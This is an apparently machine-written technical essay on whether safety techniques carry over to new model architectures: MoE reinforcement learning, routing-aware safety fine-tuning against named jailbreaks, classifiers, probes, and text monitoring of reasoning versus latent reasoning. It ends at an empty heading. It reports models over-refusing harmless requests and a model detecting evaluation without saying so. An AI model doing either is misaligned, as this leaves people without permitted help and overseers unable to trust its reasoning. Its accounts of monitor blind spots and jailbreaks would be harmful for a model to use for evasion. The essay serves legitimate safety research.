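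Transformers converted into recurrent models would allow an unusually well-controlled test, because the original and converted versions share most of their weights. *The Mamba in the Llama* finds that freezing the feed-forward layers during conversion can help. Frozen layers are still fitted to the residual stream's original coordinates, so an old steering vector or probe might work without being mapped to new ones, much as an edited text encoder still works in an image generator that keeps that encoder. Researchers could check this by testing the same vector and probe on the same harmful requests before and after conversion.

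## Engineering reports on preference training in new architectures

RLHF works on outputs and scores, whereas a steering vector has to fit a model's internal coordinates. Developers have therefore been able to keep the RLHF objective through every change of architecture so far. The algorithms that optimise this objective have not transferred as well, because they use the probability of an output under the model that produced it. This probability is noisy in MoE models, undefined for the usual samplers of flow-matching image generators, and too computationally demanding to calculate exactly for masked diffusion language models.

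### The objective since 2017

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human judgements of which of two short clips looked better. They fitted a reward model $r$ so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trained the agent to collect high scores.

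For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-3 and penalised the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{ref}$. The core of their objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. DPO pursues the same objective.

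The 2017 agents were small convolutional and fully connected networks, and GPT-3 is a dense transformer. Developers have since used the objective, or close variants of it, on mixture-of-experts language models, on dual-stream and single-stream image generators such as Qwen-Image-2.0 and Z-Image, and on masked diffusion models such as LLaDA-1.5.

### How a change of experts enters the ratio

GRPO, now a common way to optimise such rewards, samples a group of responses to each prompt. Each response gets an advantage $\hat{A}$, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response out of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Training makes the tokens of the correct response more likely and those of the others less likely.

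Generating responses is slow, so developers produce a large batch and split it into several updates. From the second update on, the model in training is no longer the one that wrote the responses. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{old}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

It also clips the ratio, so a token from a good response stops contributing to the update once $w_t$ passes an upper limit, such as 1.27.

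In a dense model, a small update moves $w_t$ only a little. In an MoE model, both probabilities also depend on the experts that the router picked, $e_t$ now and $e_{old,t}$ before:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, e_t)}{\pi_{old}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, e_{old,t})}.$$

The router in the earlier example scores three experts 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 and picks the top two. If an update raises the third score to 1.1, the third expert replaces the second. If the token's probability then rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the ratio of new to old probability is 1.5, and clipping discards the token even though the weights have barely changed.

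Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that after each update of the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, roughly 10% of the experts activated for the same response were different. With plain GRPO, the resulting swings in the importance ratio kept training from converging properly.

Experts can also change when the weights don't. Developers usually generate text with one program, the inference engine, and compute updates with another, the training engine. The two round numbers differently, which is enough to tip a close decision between two experts. In a second paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write the full ratio as a product. If $\mu$ is the model as the inference engine runs it and $\pi$ is the model as the training engine runs it, then, leaving out the prompt and earlier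 tokens,

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid e^{\pi}_t)}{\mu_{old}(y_t \mid e^{\mu}_{old,t})} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{old}(y_t \mid e^{\pi}_{old,t})}{\mu_{old}(y_t \mid e^{\mu}_{old,t})}}_{\text{two engines}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid e^{\pi}_t)}{\pi_{old}(y_t \mid e^{\pi}_{old,t})}}_{\text{old and new weights}} .$$

Routing can disturb either factor. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the first by running the same responses to 2,048 maths problems through both engines. About 10% of the routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B selected different experts. Because the model has 48 layers, 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one of them.

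The KL divergence between the two engines' predictions was 0.00154 for this model and 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. The models also differ in size. But when Ma and colleagues made the training engine use the experts the inference engine had picked, the MoE model's divergence fell to 0.00075, which removes almost 90% of its excess over the dense model. The weights and the text stayed the same, so routing must cause most of the excess.

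### Sequence-level ratios and routing replay

One remedy is to stop using a ratio for each token. The method that Zheng, Liu and colleagues introduced, GSPO, computes one ratio for the whole response:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{old}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so a few swapped experts hardly affect it. In a response of 2,000 tokens, if one token has a ratio of 1.5 and the others stay at 1, then $s$ is 1.0002. GSPO's limits are correspondingly tight, at 0.9997 and 1.0004, and it keeps or drops entire responses.

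Qwen3-30B-A3B learned faster with GSPO than with GRPO, even though GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The Qwen team used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes runs on the same model with and without the new sequence-level weights. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole responses rather than from the weights.

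The other remedy, routing replay, keeps the token ratios and holds the choice of experts fixed. Ma and colleagues' version, R3, records which experts the inference engine picks for each token and makes the training engine use the same ones. The training engine then weights those experts by their current scores, as in ordinary top-$k$ routing.

In the example, replay keeps the first two experts, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, even after the third expert's score rises to 1.1. An older version, R2, records the training engine's choices under the old weights, so it corrects only the second factor of the ratio.

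Ma and colleagues compared GRPO with and without R3. The table gives the best score from each run, which makes the runs that later collapsed look better than their final scores would.

| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, maths, 8 updates per batch | 48.8 (collapsed at step 120) | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, maths, 1 update per batch | 62.2 (collapsed at step 60) | 71.8 |
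| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, maths, 1 update per batch | 61.7 (collapsed at step 105) | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software engineering | 31.8 (collapsed at step 90) | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, maths | 23.6 (collapsed at step 100) | 26.4 |

None of the runs with R3 collapsed, and R3 slowed training by only 3.45%. GSPO was also stable in the first setting, where it scored 66.8 without R3 and 69.0 with it.

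In experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, Zheng, Lin and colleagues found that replay helped only when they split each batch into several updates. With one update per batch, R3 reduced the difference between the two engines but didn't improve the results. A basic algorithm was the most stable, provided it corrected for that difference. With two, four or eight updates, training without replay or without clipping collapsed early. R2 worked better with two updates, and R3 with four or eight. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Ma and colleagues saw a benefit even with one update because their runs were short, at most 180 steps, and used more precise arithmetic for inference.

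If this is right, an MoE model needs a new mechanism only when developers reuse each batch to save time, as they do in most large training runs.

### The dispute over replay

Replay trains the model through experts that its router might no longer pick. Zheng, Lin and colleagues had already pointed out that this changes the policy being optimised, and several groups have since proposed alternatives.

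Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, make the objection precise. If the current router would pick an expert that is missing from the record, replay gives that expert no gradient from the token, while an expert that the router has abandoned may still get one. For a response $y$, the gradient changes by

$$\Delta(y) = g_\theta(y; R^{\mu}) - g_\theta(y; R^{\pi}),$$

where $R^{\mu}$ is the recorded routing and $R^{\pi}$ is the current one. Jin and colleagues prove that this difference can be nonzero, but the proof doesn't show how large it is in practice.

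Their own method leaves the routing alone and drops the responses whose routing has changed most, 8% by default. For each layer, it compares how often the two engines used each expert over the whole response. This is a coarse measure, since two tokens that swap experts cancel out. They combine the filter with truncated importance sampling (TIS), which weights each token by the ratio between the engines but caps the weight, here at 2. The table shows the best accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition:

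| Updates per batch | GRPO | GRPO with R3 | GRPO with TIS | GRPO with TIS and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| 16 | 53.4 | 61.0 | 70.6 | 77.0 |
| Asynchronous | 63.4 | 68.7 | 65.0 | 71.2 |

In the asynchronous runs, generation and training proceed in parallel, so the responses often come from an older version of the model.

The first row matches Zheng, Lin and colleagues' finding that replay doesn't help when each batch is used for only one update. The third row is harder to reconcile with their work. Their basic algorithm included TIS, with a cap of 5, and training still collapsed without replay, whereas TIS without replay held up well for Jin and colleagues. The two groups started from different versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and allowed responses of different lengths, and either difference could matter. Jin and colleagues tested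 replay without TIS but tested their filter only with TIS, so part of the filter's lead over replay may come from TIS. Ma and colleagues did combine TIS with R3 and found the combination slightly worse than R3 alone.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PR2*, accept replay but argue that the recorded routes become outdated. They show that the error in the gradient is at most $2M\mathcal{S}$, where $M$ bounds the size of the gradient and $\mathcal{S}$ is the distance between the current and the replayed routing. With ordinary top-$k$ routing, $\mathcal{S}$ is either 0 or 1, so the bound gives little information about partial changes. Their method adds a small predictor to each router that estimates how the routing will change, and it records the predicted experts. On AIME 2024, it reached 40.3%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary replay and 30.9% for GSPO.

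Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* that freezing the router and replaying its choices both hurt performance. Their method instead gives less weight to tokens whose router scores have changed a lot. It averaged 77.1 on five maths tests, slightly above GSPO's 76.4. Plain GRPO averaged 71.5, below the 74.2 the model averaged before training.

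Defenders of replay say it holds less constant than critics suggest. *T1* (2026), a September report on training agents that work in a computer terminal, points out that replay takes only the selection of experts from the record. The weights on those experts still come from the router's current scores, so the router keeps learning. The selected experts are also exactly those that produced the response.

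Developers are just as divided over whether to use replay. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important MoE-specific change for stable training. That model uses one expert per token, so swapping the expert replaces the layer's whole output. The training system described in *Miles v0.1* (2026) makes replay optional and leaves it off in its reference run for GLM-5.2. In tests of another system, *Relax* (2026), replay cut the mismatch between the engines by about 38%, but rewards followed the same path with and without it.

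Replay may also work best alongside other corrections. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied asynchronous training in which responses come from a version of the model up to eight updates old. In one run at that lag, the test score peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14. They got their best results at both short and long lags by combining GSPO, replay and a clipping limit that tightens for the most outdated tokens.

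There is good evidence that routing destabilises GRPO when developers reuse batches, but much weaker evidence about which remedy is best. Most of the comparisons use versions of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Image generators with deterministic samplers

A flow-matching generator has a different problem. It predicts a velocity $v_\theta$, which also changed the loss in concept erasure, and its usual sampler follows that velocity in small steps from noise at $t = 0$ to an image at $t = 1$:

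$$x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + v_\theta(x_t, t)\,\Delta .$$

Only the starting noise is random. After that, each step has exactly one possible result. If an update changes the weights slightly, the new model moves to a slightly different point and has zero probability of landing exactly on the old one, so the ratio that GRPO needs doesn't exist.

Flow-GRPO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, restores randomness at each step without changing the overall distribution of images, apart from the error that comes from taking finite steps. In the notation used here, the new step is

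$$x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + \Big[ v_\theta - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2(1-t)}\,(x_t - t\,v_\theta) \Big]\Delta + \sigma_t \sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The term $x_t - t\,v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the current picture. The step removes a little of that noise and adds new noise to compensate.

Each step now has a bell-shaped distribution with a known centre and width, so the ratio is easy to compute. Suppose the old model's step for one pixel is centred on 0.10 and the new model's on 0.12, both with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the sampled value was 0.15. The new model is 1.38 times as likely as the old one to produce that value. Training can then proceed as for a language model, with denoising steps in place of tokens. After training, developers can return to the deterministic sampler.

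Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the right objects in the right colours and positions. The method works as an optimiser, but GenEval doesn't measure safety.

The sampler causes this problem, not the layout of the layers. A U-Net trained with flow matching would have the same problem, while a transformer with a sampler that adds noise at every step would not. Image generators adopted transformers and flow matching at about the same time, so it would be easy to blame the transformer by mistake.

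### Language models that don't write from left to right

An ordinary language model computes the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A single pass through the network provides all of these probabilities. A masked diffusion model fills in masked positions in an order that can vary, so computing the exact probability of a response requires accounting for every possible order. A ten-token response has 3,628,800 possible orders even if the model fills in one token at a time.

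Developers therefore use an estimate. One common choice is a lower bound on the log-probability:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,m}\Big[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \in m} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{\setminus m}, x)\Big],$$

where $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $m$ is a random set of positions that includes each token with probability $t$, and $y_{\setminus m}$ is the rest of the response. To estimate the bound, the trainer hides random parts of the response and checks how well the model restores them.

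The estimate is noisy, and preference training compares several such estimates, so their noise can add up. LLaDA-1.5 was trained with a form of DPO that reduces the noise by spreading the computation over more random values of $t$ and by using the same masks for the model being trained and the reference model.

The estimate used in diffu-GRPO takes less compute. It hides the whole response and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token in a single pass, which ignores the links between tokens. If the answer is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles", each word has a probability of one half at its position, so the product gives "New York" a probability of one quarter instead of one half.

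The order of writing also affects what safety training should teach. In an ordinary model, a refusal usually begins with a few words of apology, and the rest of the reply follows from them. A masked diffusion model may fill in the middle of a reply before the beginning, so training it to open with a refusal gives less protection. A2D, a defence proposed by Jeung and colleagues in 2025, keeps the refusal objective from ordinary models but changes the training targets. It hides random parts of harmful responses and trains the model to predict the end-of-text marker at the hidden positions, wherever they are. The model can then stop at any point, whatever order it writes in. When an attack supplied parts of a harmful reply in advance, A2D reduced its success rate on LLaDA from over 80% to 1.3%.

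### Safety fine-tuning that works through the router

A2D is an exception in this literature because it measures safety. Most stability experiments on MoE models use mathematical reasoning tasks, with some logic and programming. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes preference tuning, in which a learned model scores the response, from training in which a program checks the answer. The MoE experiments mainly use the second kind. They show that developers had to rebuild training machinery that RLHF also uses. But a stable run can still teach the wrong behaviour, so these experiments are weak evidence about whether the resulting models refuse harmful requests as reliably as before.

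Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested this more directly by fine-tuning MoE models to refuse jailbreak prompts. They found that ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, can lower its loss by strengthening experts that were already safe or by making the router more conservative, without correcting the experts responsible for harmful replies. Unlearning can similarly lower its loss by changing the router instead of the experts.

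To test for the shortcut, they recorded which experts the original OLMoE model used while reading each jailbreak prompt. They then forced the fine-tuned models to use those experts while reading the same prompts. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless. RASA is Liang and colleagues' proposed method.

| Jailbreak | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With original routing | RASA | With original routing |
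|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Ordinary fine-tuning appeared to work almost perfectly, but when the original routing was restored, between about a quarter and a half of the improvement remained. Fine-tuning had therefore corrected some experts, but not enough.

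The comparison somewhat favours RASA, because RASA changes the routing much less than ordinary fine-tuning does, so restoring the original routing disturbs the model less. But this doesn't weaken the main finding that much of the safety from ordinary fine-tuning depended on the new routing.

RASA first looks for the responsible experts. It pairs a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version of the same request that succeeds, and computes for each expert $e$ in layer $\ell$

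$$\Delta_{\ell,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{refused request}).$$

An expert that is active for 30% of the successful jailbreaks and 10% of the refused requests has a difference of 0.20. RASA selects the experts with the largest differences, about 10% to 15% per layer. It then alternates between two steps. In the first, it freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to refuse. In the second, it freezes the experts and trains the router to treat jailbreaks like the plain requests that the model already refuses.

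Two further tests on OLMoE support the choice of experts. When Liang and colleagues restored the selected experts' old weights, the share of harmless replies fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 0.92. When they copied only the repaired experts into the original model, the share rose from 0.10 to 0.74. An attack designed to steer around the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time against RASA and 60% of the time against ordinary fine-tuning.

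The protection is less general than these figures suggest. Liang and colleagues report consistent improvements on jailbreaks that were absent from training, but in the 12 cases where they trained OLMoE or Qwen3-30B-A3B on one kind of jailbreak and tested it on another, the share of harmless replies rose in six and fell in six. When they trained on all three kinds together, the share was at least 98% on each. An extended version of RASA produced harmless replies only 45% to 55% of the time against an adaptive attack spread over several turns of conversation.

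RASA also makes models refuse more harmless requests. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it raised the share refused from 5% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the training data, though ordinary fine-tuning raised it to at least 50%.

Liang and colleagues trained on written refusals rather than with a reward, so their results don't show whether RLHF produces the same shortcut. Routing replay might make the shortcut harder to learn, because each update has to pass through the experts that generated the response. But the router can still learn under replay, and it could send similar prompts to different experts in the next batch. There seems to be no published experiment that trains an MoE model on a safety reward with and without replay and then restores the original routing.

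## What developers keep when they release a new model

Besides RLHF, developers carry other safeguards from one release to the next. They put classifiers around their models, filter training data, and monitor the models' activations and written reasoning. Their documents describe these safeguards in detail but rarely mention architecture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has more than 300 pages but no section on the design of the network. If a safeguard from an older Claude model still works on these two, outsiders can't tell whether it survived a change of architecture or whether the architecture stayed the same. Training data, size and fine-tuning also usually change between releases.

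When developers changed a safeguard in their 2025 and 2026 releases, they usually cited cost, false alarms or the models' growing abilities.

### Classifiers outside the model

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests and replies and blocks the dangerous ones. It handles only text, so it works the same way whether the model that wrote the text is dense, MoE or recurrent.

The history of Anthropic's classifiers is unusually well documented. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The constitution is a set of written rules about what to block and allow. Anthropic uses the rules to generate example conversations of both kinds, then fine-tunes a small language model to tell them apart.

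For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid testers to attack four versions of the system. The table shows how much computation each version uses relative to the oldest. A breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Guarded model | Built from | Cost | Breaches found |
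|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller internal model | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | A small internal model, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A linear probe, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

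Developers kept the same method of rules, generated conversations and fine-tuning throughout, but they replaced the finished classifiers for reasons other than a change in the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the classifier built from Haiku 3.5 to save computation, while the guarded model was still Opus 4. They credit part of the saving to "architectural optimizations" in the newer models, which they don't describe. They also dropped the separate output classifier because some replies can be judged only alongside the request.

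None of these tests keeps the classifier fixed while swapping the guarded model, so they don't measure portability directly. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the swap from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 hardly matters, because earlier work found that the system's strength depends mostly on the strength of the classifier. The breach counts for the three newer versions are also too small to rank them.

Anthropic kept the classifiers in later releases and changed what they block. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with the chemical and biological weapons classifiers that Anthropic had used on all its recent leading models. Anthropic also added new classifiers for cybersecurity, a wider range of biology and chemistry, attempts to train other models on Fable 5's outputs, and work on frontier AI development. Within two days of publishing the system card, it revised how the AI-development safeguard behaves.

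Fable 5's biology classifier at first blocked almost every biology question, because refining it before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months. An older, less capable Claude model answered the blocked questions instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), in August the company rewrote the constitution, updated the training data and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. The classifier was still guarding the same model, so the retraining had nothing to do with a new architecture.

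Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, lists the same expanded biological safeguards used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The cybersecurity classifiers enforce the same policy as on Opus 5, but with a temporarily wider safety margin because the new model is more capable. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic aimed to block the same risky exchanges as on Fable 5 but relaxed the rules on searching for software vulnerabilities.

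A model's capability also determines whether it gets the strictest safeguards. In its May 2025 report on these safeguards, Anthropic reserved the right to switch them off for a model that turns out to be below the company's danger threshold.

One feature of the newer classifiers, checking a reply in batches of tokens as it appears, does depend on the guarded model writing from left to right. With a masked diffusion model, a classifier would have to wait for the finished reply or be trained to judge text with gaps. An engineer could probably make either change without a new mechanism.

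### Filtering the training data

Classifiers, like erasure methods that act during generation, offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights. Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before the model can learn from it. A filtered dataset is also one of the few artefacts that work with any architecture, since a developer can train a U-Net, a transformer or a recurrent model on the same files.

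Stability AI used an automatic filter to remove explicit pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.1. In Lu and colleagues' nudity test, the detector found 586 exposed body parts in pictures from version 2.1 and 743 in pictures from version 1.4. The count was 21% lower for version 2.1, whereas editing version 1.4 with MACE lowered it by 85%. The filter may have been too lenient. Stability AI had used a much stricter one for version 2.0 but relaxed it for 2.1 because it also removed many harmless pictures of people. A new kind of backbone can't explain the weak result, because versions 1.4 and 2.1 both use a U-Net, though their text encoders differ.

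Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, allows a cleaner comparison because the company also tested a similar version without the filter. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the architecture is presumably the same. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily as post-training grew. The company traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept general programming tasks.

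In Moonshot's test, a model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts per task. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

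The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But that reversed only about a sixth of the gain since Kimi K3, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Although Moonshot had no trouble applying the filter, general improvements from further training outweighed its effect, and the architecture probably didn't even change. A new model can therefore be more dangerous than the old one even when a safeguard carries over fully.

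Moonshot had the more modest goal of not releasing open weights that are better at hacking than the best models already available. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scores 85.7% on the same test, so the filter moved K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. The standard loosens each time a competitor releases a stronger model. NIST, the US standards agency, had already found Kimi K3 more capable at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June.

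### Probes in production

A probe can do much of a classifier's work at a tiny fraction of the cost, because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. But this ties it to that model. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers at token $t$ into one long vector $\psi_t$ and estimate the probability of harm as

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b).$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for every activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, $w$ has 188,416 weights, and applying them takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion operations per token. Like a steering vector, $w$ can't simply be moved to the next model.

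Cunningham and colleagues fitted a probe to Claude Sonnet 4 for their experiments, but the production system reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An engineer can reuse the text of the training conversations by running it through the new model, recording the activations and fitting new weights. About a quarter of the available conversations was enough, and adding more did not help.

The training method needed two changes, neither of which depends on the type of layer. It now averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. It also gives more weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest for harm, because each label covers a whole conversation and the opening may be harmless.

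In the production system, the probe watches every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The final score for these is

$$z = 0.55\, z_{probe} + 0.45\, z_{classifier}.$$

If the probe gives 2.0 and the classifier gives −1.0, the combined score is 0.65. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they make different mistakes. In a month of tests on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 would require a new probe but not necessarily a new classifier. The weights in the formula and the alarm threshold might also need adjusting.

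Google has also deployed probes to detect misuse of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Retraining older probe designs on the new model was not enough, because Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of very long ones.

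The average is the problem. Suppose a dangerous passage has 100 tokens that score 3 each, and every other token scores −1. In an input of 200 tokens the average is 1, but in one of 100,000 tokens it is −0.996. Kramár and colleagues replaced the overall average with the highest average in any window of ten tokens:

$$s = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

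where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight. With equal weights, the example now scores 3 at either length. The redesigned probe missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long ordinary inputs. Taking a maximum also has risks, since a long input offers more chances for a false alarm. Two related designs flagged 44% and 82% of the long ordinary inputs.

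An older design trained on long inputs also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much, so the redesign mainly saves money. Architecture also affects probes indirectly. Developers adopt linear attention and similar layers partly to make long inputs affordable, and a probe may fail on those inputs even if it can read the new layers.

A more direct change has already reached one large model. *Kimi K3* uses Attention Residuals, which alter the residual stream itself. Instead of receiving a plain sum of the earlier layers' outputs, each layer chooses how much to take from each of them, which in simplified form gives

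$$h_\ell = \sum_{i<\ell} \alpha_{\ell,i}\, F_i .$$

Here $F_i$ is the output of an earlier layer and $\alpha_{\ell,i}$ is the weight that layer $\ell$ gives it. A probe can still read $h_\ell$, so refitting it should work. Steering is less certain, because a vector added at one layer may no longer reach all later layers at full strength. There seems to be no published test of either method on this design.

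Sparse autoencoders take more work to replace than probes. They are networks that learn to break a model's activations down into thousands of features, a few of which are active at a time. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained a collection of them, Gemma Scope, for its open Gemma 2 models, using about 15% as much computation as training the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It trained a new collection for Gemma 3 in 2025. Both collections are research tools, and there are far fewer reports of sparse autoencoders in production than of probes.

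### Written reasoning and models that reason in vectors

Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check this text for signs of deception or misuse. This kind of monitoring doesn't need to be tailored to the network's layers. But it can only catch reasoning that passes through text, and the architecture determines whether reasoning has to pass through text.

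In a transformer, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, at the current position or earlier ones. A 60-layer model therefore can't carry out a chain of dependent steps longer than 60 layers unless it writes a token and reads it back. After 1,000 written tokens, the chain can be up to 60,000 layers long. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues from this limit that a transformer has to put some of its reasoning into text when a task is hard enough. That text may still be dishonest or incomplete.

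*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that Mamba-style models face much the same limits as transformers on strictly sequential problems, even though their recurrent layers carry a state from token to token. The state updates are simple enough to compute for a whole text in parallel, so the state adds little depth. Switching from attention to Mamba layers therefore probably doesn't remove the need for written reasoning.

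Reasoning in internal vectors, often called latent reasoning, does remove it. An ordinary model turns its last activation $h_t$ into probabilities, picks a token $y_t$, and feeds the embedding of that token back in. Coconut, a method from Hao and colleagues at Meta (2024), skips the token:

$$x_{t+1} = E(y_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad x_{t+1} = h_t .$$

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, none of which has to correspond to a word. The extra capacity makes the method attractive to developers, but the vectors give a text monitor no text to check.

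A small GPT-2 model trained with Coconut scored 97.0% on a logic test that requires planning, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its reasoning. On school mathematics, the Coconut model scored 34.1% and the other model scored 42.9%. Hao and colleagues could translate some of the vectors back into likely words, so the reasoning wasn't completely opaque, but translating a few vectors in a small model is far from a working monitor.

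Other designs move only part of the reasoning out of the text. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model that Geiping and colleagues presented in 2025, runs the same block of layers many times before it writes each token, so more steps can take place between words.

No leading developer seems to have announced the release of a model that reasons in vectors instead of text, although closed models could do some of their reasoning this way without outsiders knowing. Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as the most capable model it had trained, still produces reasoning text.

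Developers have said they want to keep such text useful. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommend that developers measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when making training and deployment decisions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI advise against training the reasoning text directly to look acceptable, because it might then stop reflecting what the model intends. These researchers' recommendations don't commit any company to a particular architecture.

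Anthropic follows part of this advice. Its system card for Mythos 5 covers several tests of how well monitors can read the model's reasoning, including findings from the UK AI Security Institute. The company also reports that the reasoning is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than in earlier models, with more jargon. Activations showed that the model sometimes detected that it was being tested without writing so. Anthropic doesn't disclose the architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether it contributed to either result. Further training could make the reasoning less readable even if the architecture stayed the same.

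## How often techniques fail, counted across published cases

No published study seems to measure how often safety techniques fail on a new architecture. The closest source is *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should have to release small "analog" versions of their large models. It collects cases in which a safety intervention also worked on a model of another size. In one, researchers transferred steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, to another model and usually came within 5–10% of what that model's own vectors achieved. But these cases concern size rather than architecture, and they can't give a failure rate because they were compiled to show that transfer works.

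### A tally of ports

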